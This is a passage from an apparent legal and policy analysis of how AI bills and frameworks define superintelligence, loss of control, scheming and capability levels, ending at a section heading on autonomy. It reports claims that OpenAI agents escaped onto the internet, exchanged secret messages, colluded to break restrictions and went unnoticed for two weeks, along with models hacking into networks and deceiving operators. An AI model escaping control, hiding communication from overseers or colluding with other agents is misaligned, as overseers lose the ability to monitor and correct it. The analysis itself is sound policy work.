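These faults are tolerable here because nobody incurs a duty or a penalty by meeting the definition, though they would matter a great deal in a criminal law. S. 2938 places its duties on developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused, or that deployed a system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would use the definition of superintelligence to advise Congress on how likely these systems are to reach it and what the government could do, up to and including nationalisation, so a poor definition would at worst make the department's report muddled.

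The bill makes the compute figure unusually hard to change. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new figure by rule, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. This protects developers from an overreaching department but does not meet Schuett's requirement of flexibility.

### Loss of control and scheming

S. 2938 also defines "loss-of-control scenario", a term that most lists leave vague. It is a scenario in which an AI system acts against its instructions or programming, departs from its operators' rules, alters safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond its intended scope, pursues goals nobody intended, subverts oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise" behaves so unpredictably that it harms humanity.

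Under a literal reading, a chatbot that writes 130 words when its operator's instructions call for 100 has acted against its instructions, and this counts as humanity losing control. A court might read the other six items as also requiring some harm, because "otherwise" in the final item suggests that all seven are of one kind. But those six items do not state that condition, and an official filling in a form would have no reason to add it.

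The breadth of the definition could do damage here even without a penalty. The testing programme has to collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes every loss-of-control scenario. If ignoring a word limit counts as loss of control, the likelihood is close to 100% for every language model, and Congress can't use the figure to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. The department would have to use a narrower definition of its own.

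The bill defines "scheming behavior" more tightly, as behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. Playing a murderer in a detective story does not count, because the operator knows the model is playing a role. Lying to a member of the public may not count either, unless "operator" includes ordinary users. The word "to" seems to require a purpose, so the bill would cover Epoch AI's two models playing down or leaving out reruns only if they meant to mislead the researchers, which Owen and Bye left undecided.

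The definition of an adverse incident also covers a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The "and" looks like a drafting slip. Read literally, it means that a system that put half the country out of work but left civil liberties intact would not count under this part of the definition. The bill mentions self-replication only as a topic that the department must analyse, alongside automated AI development, in its plan for permanent oversight, and it defines neither term.

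### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules. According to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

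*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, had described a somewhat different law. The description below of the bill as introduced is based on *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Cappelletti and Stan, 2026), except for the precursor rule, which is based on an account in the libertarian magazine Reason.

| Element | One-page summary | Introduced bill |
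|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks |
| Threat to humanity | Can plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | Can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Lesser dangerous abilities | The new agency monitors them and supervises their removal | Any one of six "precursor" characteristics is enough to make a system illegal |

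Changing the human comparison made the ban much narrower. A "broad range" might be a few dozen tasks out of thousands, and matching people is easier than beating them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it did qualify, the summary's definition would have made Astra illegal as a superintelligence, but the introduced definition might not have, since a system can be AGI without being better than people at most things.

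The threat test is an alternative to the human comparison, so a system that could bring down civilisation would be covered even if it were much worse than humans at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. Evaluators cannot run the test directly, so they would have to infer the result from narrower abilities. They would also have to decide what resources to assume, because a system's chance of overthrowing a government depends heavily on whether it is connected to outside systems.

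The last row of the table shows the greatest expansion. The summary treated dangerous abilities as faults for an agency to find and remove. A 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and extended the ban to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The introduced bill put such abilities in a separate category. Reason reports that the bill's general test for such a "precursor" trait is whether it "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the text names six of these traits. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the company that made the system.

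The first of the six listed capabilities is to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three more: a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

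Several of these capabilities also appear in S. 2938, but with conditions attached. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill counts self-modification only if it could plausibly defeat human control and is combined with autonomy and human-level performance. In Roll Call's account of S. 5493, a system's capacity to modify its own functions is enough by itself. A recommendation system that retrains itself every night on customers' purchases could arguably fit that description.

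Who is covered depends on the verbs as much as on the traits. "Develop" and "deploy" apply to AI companies, but "possess" could also apply to a university with a downloaded model on its servers, and "fund" could apply to whoever paid for the servers.

### Does the bill outlaw today's models?

In a November 2026 article in Reason, Del Schlangen argued that the bill would outlaw models that leading laboratories have already built. Under the bill, one precursor trait is enough to make a system illegal. The sponsors' press release introducing the bill said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits.

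One trait appears to be enough under the bill. A critic reads it this way, and Roll Call reports that Casar himself drew attention to the ban on systems that display precursor characteristics. The sponsors' other documents use softer language. Stan describes a section-by-section summary that treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, but a court would apply the bill rather than the summary.

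The sponsors' statements about current models are weaker evidence than the article implies, because legislators write press releases to alarm people, and a prosecutor would still have to prove what a particular model could do. This would be easy for hacking, since the AI Security Institute has watched two OpenAI models break into a hardened network without help, which is far more than the hacking entry seems to require. It would also be easy for deception if the test is whether a model has the capacity to deceive humans, because almost every chatbot does. Weapons uplift is more doubtful, because the laboratory trial with novices found little or no benefit from 2025 models.

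Schlangen relies most on the trait of automated research. He accepts that people could argue over whether the doubling in METR's report on Anthropic amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. However, the term applies to the whole process of AI research and development. A model that writes code and runs experiments has automated only parts of that process, and the models in Epoch AI's experiment could not do the rest. The sponsors' sentence about research may therefore overstate what models can do, and if so, it shows little about what their bill would prohibit. "Greatly accelerate" supports Schlangen's conclusion better, even though people could dispute what counts as "greatly".

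One objection to the argument, based on the bill itself, is that a permanent ban on all present models would make the rest of the bill pointless. Stan reports that the pause applies to systems whose training used 10^25 or more operations, and that once it ends companies could build or sell advanced AI under a charter from the new department. The pause and charters would have little purpose if every model they applied to was already illegal, and American courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. However, a very large model trained only on protein or weather data might have none of the six traits, so there would still be models that needed charters. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. Reading the bill as a permanent ban would still allow some of those breakthroughs, but not the general-purpose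 models that most people now mean by AI.

The other reply depends on the words "could lead to". If every listed trait counts as a precursor, those words have no effect, and hacking or deception alone is enough for today's models to qualify. On a narrower reading, a trait counts only if it could lead to superintelligence. Speeding up AI research plainly could. A system doesn't become more intelligent by lying to its owner or breaking into a company's network, except perhaps where this gets it more computing power. The evidence that current models can hack is overwhelming, but on the narrower reading the case against them depends mainly on research and self-modification, where the evidence is contested.

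Schlangen's conclusion is therefore very likely right on the broad reading and arguable on the narrow one. A company could not safely rely on the narrow reading because, as Reason points out, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A laboratory that has published its own model's hacking scores would struggle to argue that it was unaware of the risk. A competitor that never ran the tests would have a better defence, so the law would create an unfortunate incentive not to test.

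### The case for a broad rule

The sponsors might answer that they intend to stop current models. The reasons given in the September release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders concern existing systems. According to the release, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and broken into other companies' systems. In July, it said, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the restrictions on them, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. All three companies had earlier promised to stop or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards, but in the sponsors' view none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar concluded that Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control".

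These incidents are a good argument for setting the legal threshold below superintelligence. Nobody thinks the July agents were better than people at most tasks, so a law covering only systems that are better would not have applied to them. The two-week delay is also an argument against a rule that only punishes harm after it happens. According to Roll Call, Sanders compares the possible damage to Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and prosecution would be of little use after an event of that size.

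Enforcement is another reason to ban earlier steps, and the sponsors could have emphasized it more. A ban that covers only superintelligence cannot be broken until someone has built it, and by then inspectors would be dealing with a system that might be able to hide from them. Banning earlier steps would let them intervene sooner. Schuett similarly recommended defining recursive self-improvement instead of AGI, but he was discussing regulation in general, where a borderline system might mean extra paperwork, whereas the penalties in S. 5493 include prison.

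Sanders and Casar liken their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear law also controls materials from which someone could make a bomb, but it defines them by measurement. A law against possessing anything that "could lead to" a nuclear weapon would cover many hospitals. Officials instead distinguish low-enriched from highly enriched uranium at 20% uranium-235, and they license reactors that use low-enriched uranium.

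The sponsors have shown why a rule should reach some existing systems, but not why it should reach every system with any one of the traits, or why the prohibition should be permanent when their stated plan for advanced AI is a temporary pause followed by licensing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who shares their fears, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The bill's supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the statements that Cappelletti quotes from two of them are about superintelligence and the path towards it, and don't address the precursor list.

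Casar has since suggested a smaller law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, he called it a priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republicans. Removing hacking and deception from the list would remove the easiest arguments that the law bans ordinary chatbots. It would also make the law depend entirely on a term that, as Reason notes, S. 5493 uses only once and does not define. The drafters would have to decide how much acceleration is too much, and METR's wide interval for Anthropic shows that acceleration is hard to measure even with a company's cooperation.

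### Laws that list harms instead

The frontier AI laws that American states have actually passed do not define AGI or superintelligence. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is built around "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

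- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition is still partly a capability list. Any one of the three routes can satisfy it, but only together with the harm. A model that can hack poses a catastrophic risk under the statute only if an attack at that scale is foreseeable. The law also disregards risk from information a model gives out if people could already get much the same information elsewhere, so the definition includes a version of the uplift comparison.

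SB 53 defines reportable deception narrowly. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and one kind is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes ordinary fiction and poker, and a laboratory doesn't have to report deception that its own tests were designed to provoke. If S. 5493 had used this wording for its entry on deceiving humans, the over-inclusion argument against that entry would mostly disappear.

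New York adopted a similar approach after negotiations. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the term "critical harm", set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and replaced most of the text with California's, including its approach to catastrophic risk. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days.

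Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. Of these, only manipulation is missing from the American texts. Its inclusion restores the persuasion entry that the Beijing signatories dropped.

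The Code also lists many capabilities, including self-replication, long-range planning, evading human oversight and automating AI research, as possible sources of risk for companies to consider when they assess a model. It does not prohibit a model for having one of them. Each company sets its own tiers of acceptable and unacceptable risk, defined largely by capabilities, and must not go ahead with a model whose risk it finds unacceptable. Companies therefore decide for themselves how much hacking ability, for example, is too much, subject to review by the Commission's AI Office.

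The definitions from California and Brussels are more workable than those from Sanders and Casar partly because the laws that use them require less of developers, not simply because they are better drafted. A developer covered by SB 53 that finds its model poses a serious catastrophic risk can carry on if it publishes a truthful account of how it manages that risk and follows its own published framework. The statute would not prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

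A harm threshold can also exclude incidents that are important warnings. SB 53 treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes no injuries from the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the sponsors' main example. Without an injury, the break-in may not have to be reported under SB 53. It would have to fall under another heading, such as the clause on deception, and lawyers could dispute whether it showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. S. 2938 would count the break-in as a loss-of-control scenario on several grounds, but it would also count a disobeyed word limit, which SB 53 sensibly excludes.

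### One model under six texts

Suppose a large American laboratory has a model that writes training code, proposes small experiments and runs them. It doubles the speed of the laboratory's research. When it works alone for more than about three hours, it loses track of its task and an engineer has to correct it. It is worse than people at most other work. Assume that it is bad at hacking and deception, doesn't alter its own functions, and can't help with weapons, although in practice a model this good at code would probably be fairly good at hacking. Its training used 2 × 10^26 operations, and the company also sells it in Europe.

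| Text | Does a definition cover the model? | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Probably not through the capability list, since faster research is not one of the three examples, though "such as" leaves room. The interim compute figure covers it | Report to the government |
| S. 2938 | It is not superintelligence, because it lacks long autonomous operation and human-level breadth. It is an "advanced" system by compute | Join the testing programme before deploying it |
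| S. 5493 | It is not superintelligence, but it very probably has a precursor characteristic, because it greatly accelerates AI research | Stop. Developing, possessing, funding or using it is illegal |
| SB 53 | The compute figure makes it a frontier model. Speeding up research is not itself a catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework and assess the risks, including those from internal use |
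| RAISE Act | As in California | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| EU Code | Its compute gives rise to a presumption of systemic risk, and automating AI research is a listed source of risk | If the company has signed, assess loss of control and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable |

Only S. 5493 forbids the model. The other measures mostly cover it because of its size, and would treat it the same way even if it contributed nothing to research.

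Suppose an engineer writes a short program that saves the model's notes every two hours and restarts it with a cleared context, so that it can work for weeks. Under S. 2938, this counts as easily modifying the model to exhibit long autonomous operation, so the original model arguably already met that condition. The model is still not superintelligence under the bill, because it remains poor at most of what people do. The next version might meet the full definition if it were as good as people at most tasks and could rewrite the program that restarts it. By then, the model would have been helping to build its own successors for a year or more.

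*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the use of AI in AI research "an especially consequential" area to watch. For anyone who expects superintelligence to come from that process, S. 5493 applies at the right time, while a definition requiring all three characteristics would apply only after much of the work is done. The drawback is that the bill prohibits a *capacity* to accelerate research, whatever the model's actual job. If a laboratory stopped using a model for research and kept it only to maintain payroll software, the model would still have that capacity, and its owner would be committing a crime by keeping it.

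## Performance levels of general intelligence

A capability list leaves open how capable a system is overall. Performance levels answer that question with a grade, which a lawmaker could in principle use as a trigger. The best-known scale, "Levels of AGI", comes from eight researchers at Google DeepMind who first posted it in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, grade AI systems by how well they perform and by how wide a range of tasks they can do. (A separate scale in the same paper grades autonomy.)

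### Six principles

The researchers began with nine existing accounts of AGI and related ideas, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew from them six principles for any good definition:

- It should describe what a system can do, not how it does it. A system need not be conscious or think as people do.
- It should require both generality and performance. A chatbot that will attempt any sum but often gets it wrong is general without being good enough.
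- It should cover cognitive tasks and also "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills make a system more general but are not required.
- It should depend on potential. A system counts once it has shown the ability, even if nobody has put it to use.
- It should rest on tasks that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score automatically.
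- It should mark out stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

Defining general intelligence by capabilities suits a legislature, because no court can examine a machine for consciousness. So does defining it by potential, because a law that waited for deployment would come too late for anyone worried about what happens inside the laboratory. But testing for potential and testing under realistic conditions can produce different grades. Morris and colleagues think the image generator DALL-E 2 performs at the "Expert" level in theory and perhaps only at the "Competent" level in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that get the best out of it. Legislators have to choose which grade counts, a choice researchers can avoid by reporting both.

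### The levels

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems, as placed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Human workers hired through a website |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program from about 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
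| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a tester would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general grade, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks. This makes "Competent AGI" much more demanding than it sounds. A median accountant is competent at accounting, but probably not also at translating Portuguese, writing software and reading X-rays.

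In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them Emerging AGI overall. The researchers also matched most other definitions of AGI to Competent AGI, but placed the one in OpenAI's charter closer to Exceptional AGI.

DeepMind's scheme has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of classification criteria, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed five levels of generality, the highest for an agent that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. Their objection matters for a legal definition because an official using DeepMind's scheme would have no clear way to classify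 a system that was excellent at law, medicine and software but useless at everything else. Such a system would be neither narrow in the ordinary sense nor general in DeepMind's.

### How many tasks is "most"?

Morris and colleagues do not specify the set of tasks, the proportion a system must pass or whether some tasks should be compulsory, and they offer no benchmark. They consider the job too complex for one group and want other organisations and disciplines to take part. They say the benchmark should be "living", meaning that testers keep adding tasks to it.

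"Levels of AGI" gives slightly inconsistent hints about the pass mark. One passage requires the specified performance on "most" tasks, another requires a system to pass "the majority" of the benchmark, and a third gives the expected figure as "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 72% of tasks is a Competent AGI by the first two standards but probably not by the third.

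The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the pass mark. Suppose a committee picks 100 tasks, and a model passes all 55 that involve text or code and fails the rest, scoring 55%. If the committee then adds 50 coding tasks to cover software in more detail, and the model passes them all, the same model scores 105 out of 150, or 70%. There is also no obvious neutral list to start from, and "most" would mean something different for each list. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, mention an American database with 232 work activities and a European one with about 14,000 skills, while psychologists' theories of cognition tend to have ten or twenty main categories.

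### DeepMind's later placements

According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the systems of about 2024 were still only Emerging AGI on this scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper, describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Shane Legg co-wrote both this paper and the levels paper. It was posted in June 2026, and its present version also mentions later results, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI generated in a single batch. The people who devised the Competent AGI level evidently think a system can do that and still fall short of it.

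The meaning of the grades has shifted. Genewein and colleagues equate Competent AGI with "median human-level" performance on most cognitive tasks, dropping the word "skilled", which makes the standard easier to meet. Their standard for superintelligence is much harder than the one in the levels paper, which required a system to outperform every individual human. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, applies the word "superintelligence" to a system that matches people, provided it also meets the bill's conditions on autonomy and self-modification.

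In September 2026, after OpenAI had released Astra, DeepMind's Legg rejected statements by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AGI had arrived, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. He kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition. The report also gives yet another standard, DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain.

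If Brockman had the charter's definition in mind, and if "minimal AGI" is roughly Level 2, he placed Astra near Level 4 while Legg placed it at Level 1. The scale was meant to let people compare models, but it has not settled this disagreement because it has no benchmark. Both men work for companies with a commercial interest in the answer, so a law that used these levels could not reasonably let developers grade their own models.

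### From a grade to a profile

DeepMind's next framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), would score a system separately on ten cognitive faculties, with no overall grade. The faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then plot the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty to produce a "cognitive profile".

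Burnell and colleagues show only hypothetical profiles. They find large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. In the company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public competition to build the missing evaluations. DeepMind was thus still looking for basic tests more than two years after it published the scale.

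A profile shows weaknesses that a "most tasks" standard would hide. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If the pass mark were the human median in all ten, and the faculties were independent of one another, only about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would pass. People who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, so the true share is higher, but most people would still not qualify as generally intelligent.

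Morris, Altman and colleagues work through a small example of the difference between an average and a profile. They measure how far a model's score *x* lies from the human mean *μ*, in units of the human standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

They cap *z* at a limit such as ±3 so that one extreme score can't dominate the average. On a mathematics competition where expert humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which gives *z* = 1.99, or about the top 3% of those experts. On a test of visual reasoning it scored 41% against a human mean of 64.2%, which gives *z* = −1.02, or about the bottom 16%. The average of the two is 0.49, which is above the human mean even though the model did much worse than most people at visual reasoning. The later Gemini 3 Pro had *z* values of 2.29 and 0.47 on the same tests.

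They also calculate a "jaggedness index", the standard deviation of a model's *z*-scores, which fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models. The index measures only unevenness, so a system that performed equally badly on every task would score zero. The researchers chose two tasks only to illustrate the method, so the figures are weak evidence of how uneven Gemini is.

### The OECD's nine scales

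The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They profile AI on nine scales of five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and Level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The ratings below, from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, describe the best systems of November 2024.

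| Domain | Level | What held systems back |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning and a tendency to invent facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception and no sense of identity |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models were too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | Language models alone rated only 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
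| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from experience of the world |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the object |
| Manipulation | 2 | Cluttered and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with several steps, and reliable work with people |

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the experts used formal tests where they could find them and otherwise relied on competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement. They had no formal tests for social interaction or creativity. The rule for awarding a level varies within the report. The overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability at that level, reliably,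 while the chapter on method requires "all aspects". Language models' Level 3 rating for language follows the looser rule, since the experts thought the models still lacked some of what that level describes.

The ratings are now very old. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but no newer ratings seem to have appeared. The rating of 2 for problem solving is based partly on the view that language models reasoned unreliably, which is hard to maintain after the mathematics of autumn 2026.

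The OECD grades the state of the art in each domain, so a regulator could not use even a fresh set of ratings to classify a product. The creativity rating of 3 is based on AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, and the robotics ratings are based on delivery robots and industrial machines. No single system had all of these ratings. Averaging the nine ratings would also make no sense, because the levels mean different things on different scales. The experts expected AI to stop inventing facts at Level 5 of the knowledge scale but to start evaluating knowledge critically at Level 3 of the metacognition scale, and some scales compare AI with average people while others compare it with experts.

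The OECD suggests that Level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. It criticises DeepMind's top level, better than 100% of humans, as abstract and hard to measure, though "every aspect of the human ability" is not obviously easier. The more important difference is physical. Two of the nine scales concern robots and handling objects, which Morris and colleagues left out as a requirement. A system confined to a computer could therefore reach DeepMind's highest level and never count as AGI for the OECD. (The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the first release.)

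The indicators work well for the way the OECD has since used them. A 2026 OECD paper compares the profile of current AI with the abilities each occupation requires, and treats a smaller gap as a sign that AI may affect the job more. This comparison does not require deciding whether AI is general, and an error of one level on one scale distorts an estimate rather than making someone criminally liable.

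### Writing "Competent AGI" into a statute

Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress, and hoped shared definitions would also help regulators set clear criteria. But they called their own placements approximate, and said that unambiguous classification would need a standard benchmark. Researchers can work without that precision. Genewein and colleagues, for example, write that they don't need a precise threshold for AGI, since intelligence is a continuum and their argument requires only a large gap between AGI and superintelligence. A court deciding whether a company needed a licence would require a precise threshold.

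Suppose a legislature required a licence to release any "Competent AGI" and copied the definition from the levels paper. To make this enforceable, the statute or an agency acting under it would have to add:

- a dated list of tasks, with rules for changing it
- the share of tasks a system must pass, and any it must pass whatever its total
- the people who set the human score, and how testers calculate it
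- the tools, prompts and extra training that testers may use
- an independent tester, and a deadline for submitting a system.

Burnell and colleagues want the benchmark tasks kept private, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability being tested, but developers are entitled to know what the legal test measures. School examination boards use a workable compromise, publishing the syllabus and sample questions but keeping the real paper secret. The "living" benchmark is harder to reconcile with law. If testers add difficult tasks every year, a model's grade can fall, and a model that needed a licence one year might not need one the next. The statute could avoid this by requiring that each model be graded only once, on the edition in force when its developer submits it, but the grade would then not reflect any improvement after release.

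Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what users encounter and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. For a regulator this is a loophole, because a company could sell a bare model that falls just short of Competent and leave its customers to add the tools. The wording in Executive Order 14110 about models that someone "could easily" modify was meant to close a similar gap.

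However a law is drafted, a developer cannot know before training whether a model will reach the 50th percentile on most tasks. A performance level can therefore work as a condition for releasing a finished system, but it would be a poor basis for a criminal ban on building one.

### Duties that rise by level

A legislature could attach a different duty to each level, perhaps a published profile for Emerging AGI, independent testing for Competent, a licence for Expert and a prohibition at the top. Morris and colleagues liken their scale to the levels of driving automation, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also makes this comparison when it summarizes the scheme. But the driving levels describe how the car and the person share the driving, not how well the car drives, so their success is better evidence for grading autonomy than for grading performance.

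The levels paper connects its grades to risks. It expects mass job losses to become a concern at Expert AGI, and places many of the worries about human extinction at the two highest levels. Below Expert, it attributes the danger mostly to what people do with AI. Some risks shrink at higher levels, since an Expert system makes fewer mistakes than an Emerging one. A sensible law would therefore impose different kinds of duties at different levels, and might relax rules about accuracy and tighten those about control as the level rises.

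Events have not followed this order. OpenAI's agents carried out the July break-in without being told to, although DeepMind's researchers would not rate such models even Competent overall. The AI Security Institute's network tests provide similar evidence. If a law tied duties to DeepMind's levels, all of these systems would have been in the lowest tier. Such a law would also depend on systems spending some time at each level. Morris and colleagues warn that progress may be uneven and that learning to acquire new skills could speed it up. If so, a model might pass from Emerging to Expert between official tests.

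Most of the trouble comes from systems that reach different levels in different domains. Take a model that is Superhuman at chess, Exceptional at hacking, Competent at writing and Emerging at nearly everything else. Its legal treatment would depend on how the statute combined the grades:

| Rule | Overall level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The level reached on most tasks | 1 | The lightest duties, despite the hacking |
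| The highest level in any domain | 5 | The heaviest duties, which would also apply to Stockfish |
| The lowest level in any domain | 1 | A developer can stay at the bottom by leaving one weakness in place |
| A separate level for each domain | None | Heavy duties for hacking and light ones for writing |

Treating this model sensibly requires a separate level for each domain. Anthropic's first safety policy, published at about the same time as the levels paper, took a similar approach. It modeled its tiers on laboratory biosafety levels and required stricter containment for particular dangerous abilities, without grading general intelligence. Morris and colleagues suggested adding tests for such abilities to any AGI benchmark, so that a grade would give some information about danger.

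A legislature that takes this route has to decide which domains matter, so it is writing a capability list. Percentiles could still improve such a list by specifying how skilled a system must be, which the entries often don't do. "At least as good as 90% of professional security testers" is a much clearer standard for hacking than the entry in the Sanders–Casar bill, and it would exclude a chatbot that knows a few simple tricks. But percentiles work only for tasks that people also do. People can't copy themselves to another computer, so a system's ability to do so can't be ranked against theirs. Nor does a system's own rank among biologists measure how much it would help someone else make a weapon.

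## Levels of autonomy

Performance grades describe how well a system does a task. Autonomy is how much the system does without human direction or approval, and it can vary independently of performance. A chess program stronger than any person has very little autonomy if it only suggests moves to a player, while a crude spam filter deletes messages without supervision. Legislators care about autonomy because an unattended system can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, and S. 2938 includes long autonomous operation among its conditions for superintelligence.

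*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through thousands of sums in the background. An agent with a web browser and a code editor has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask its user what to do. Autonomy is therefore partly a design decision, and a developer can often change it by rewriting the software around a model, without retraining the model.

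### Grading the AI's role

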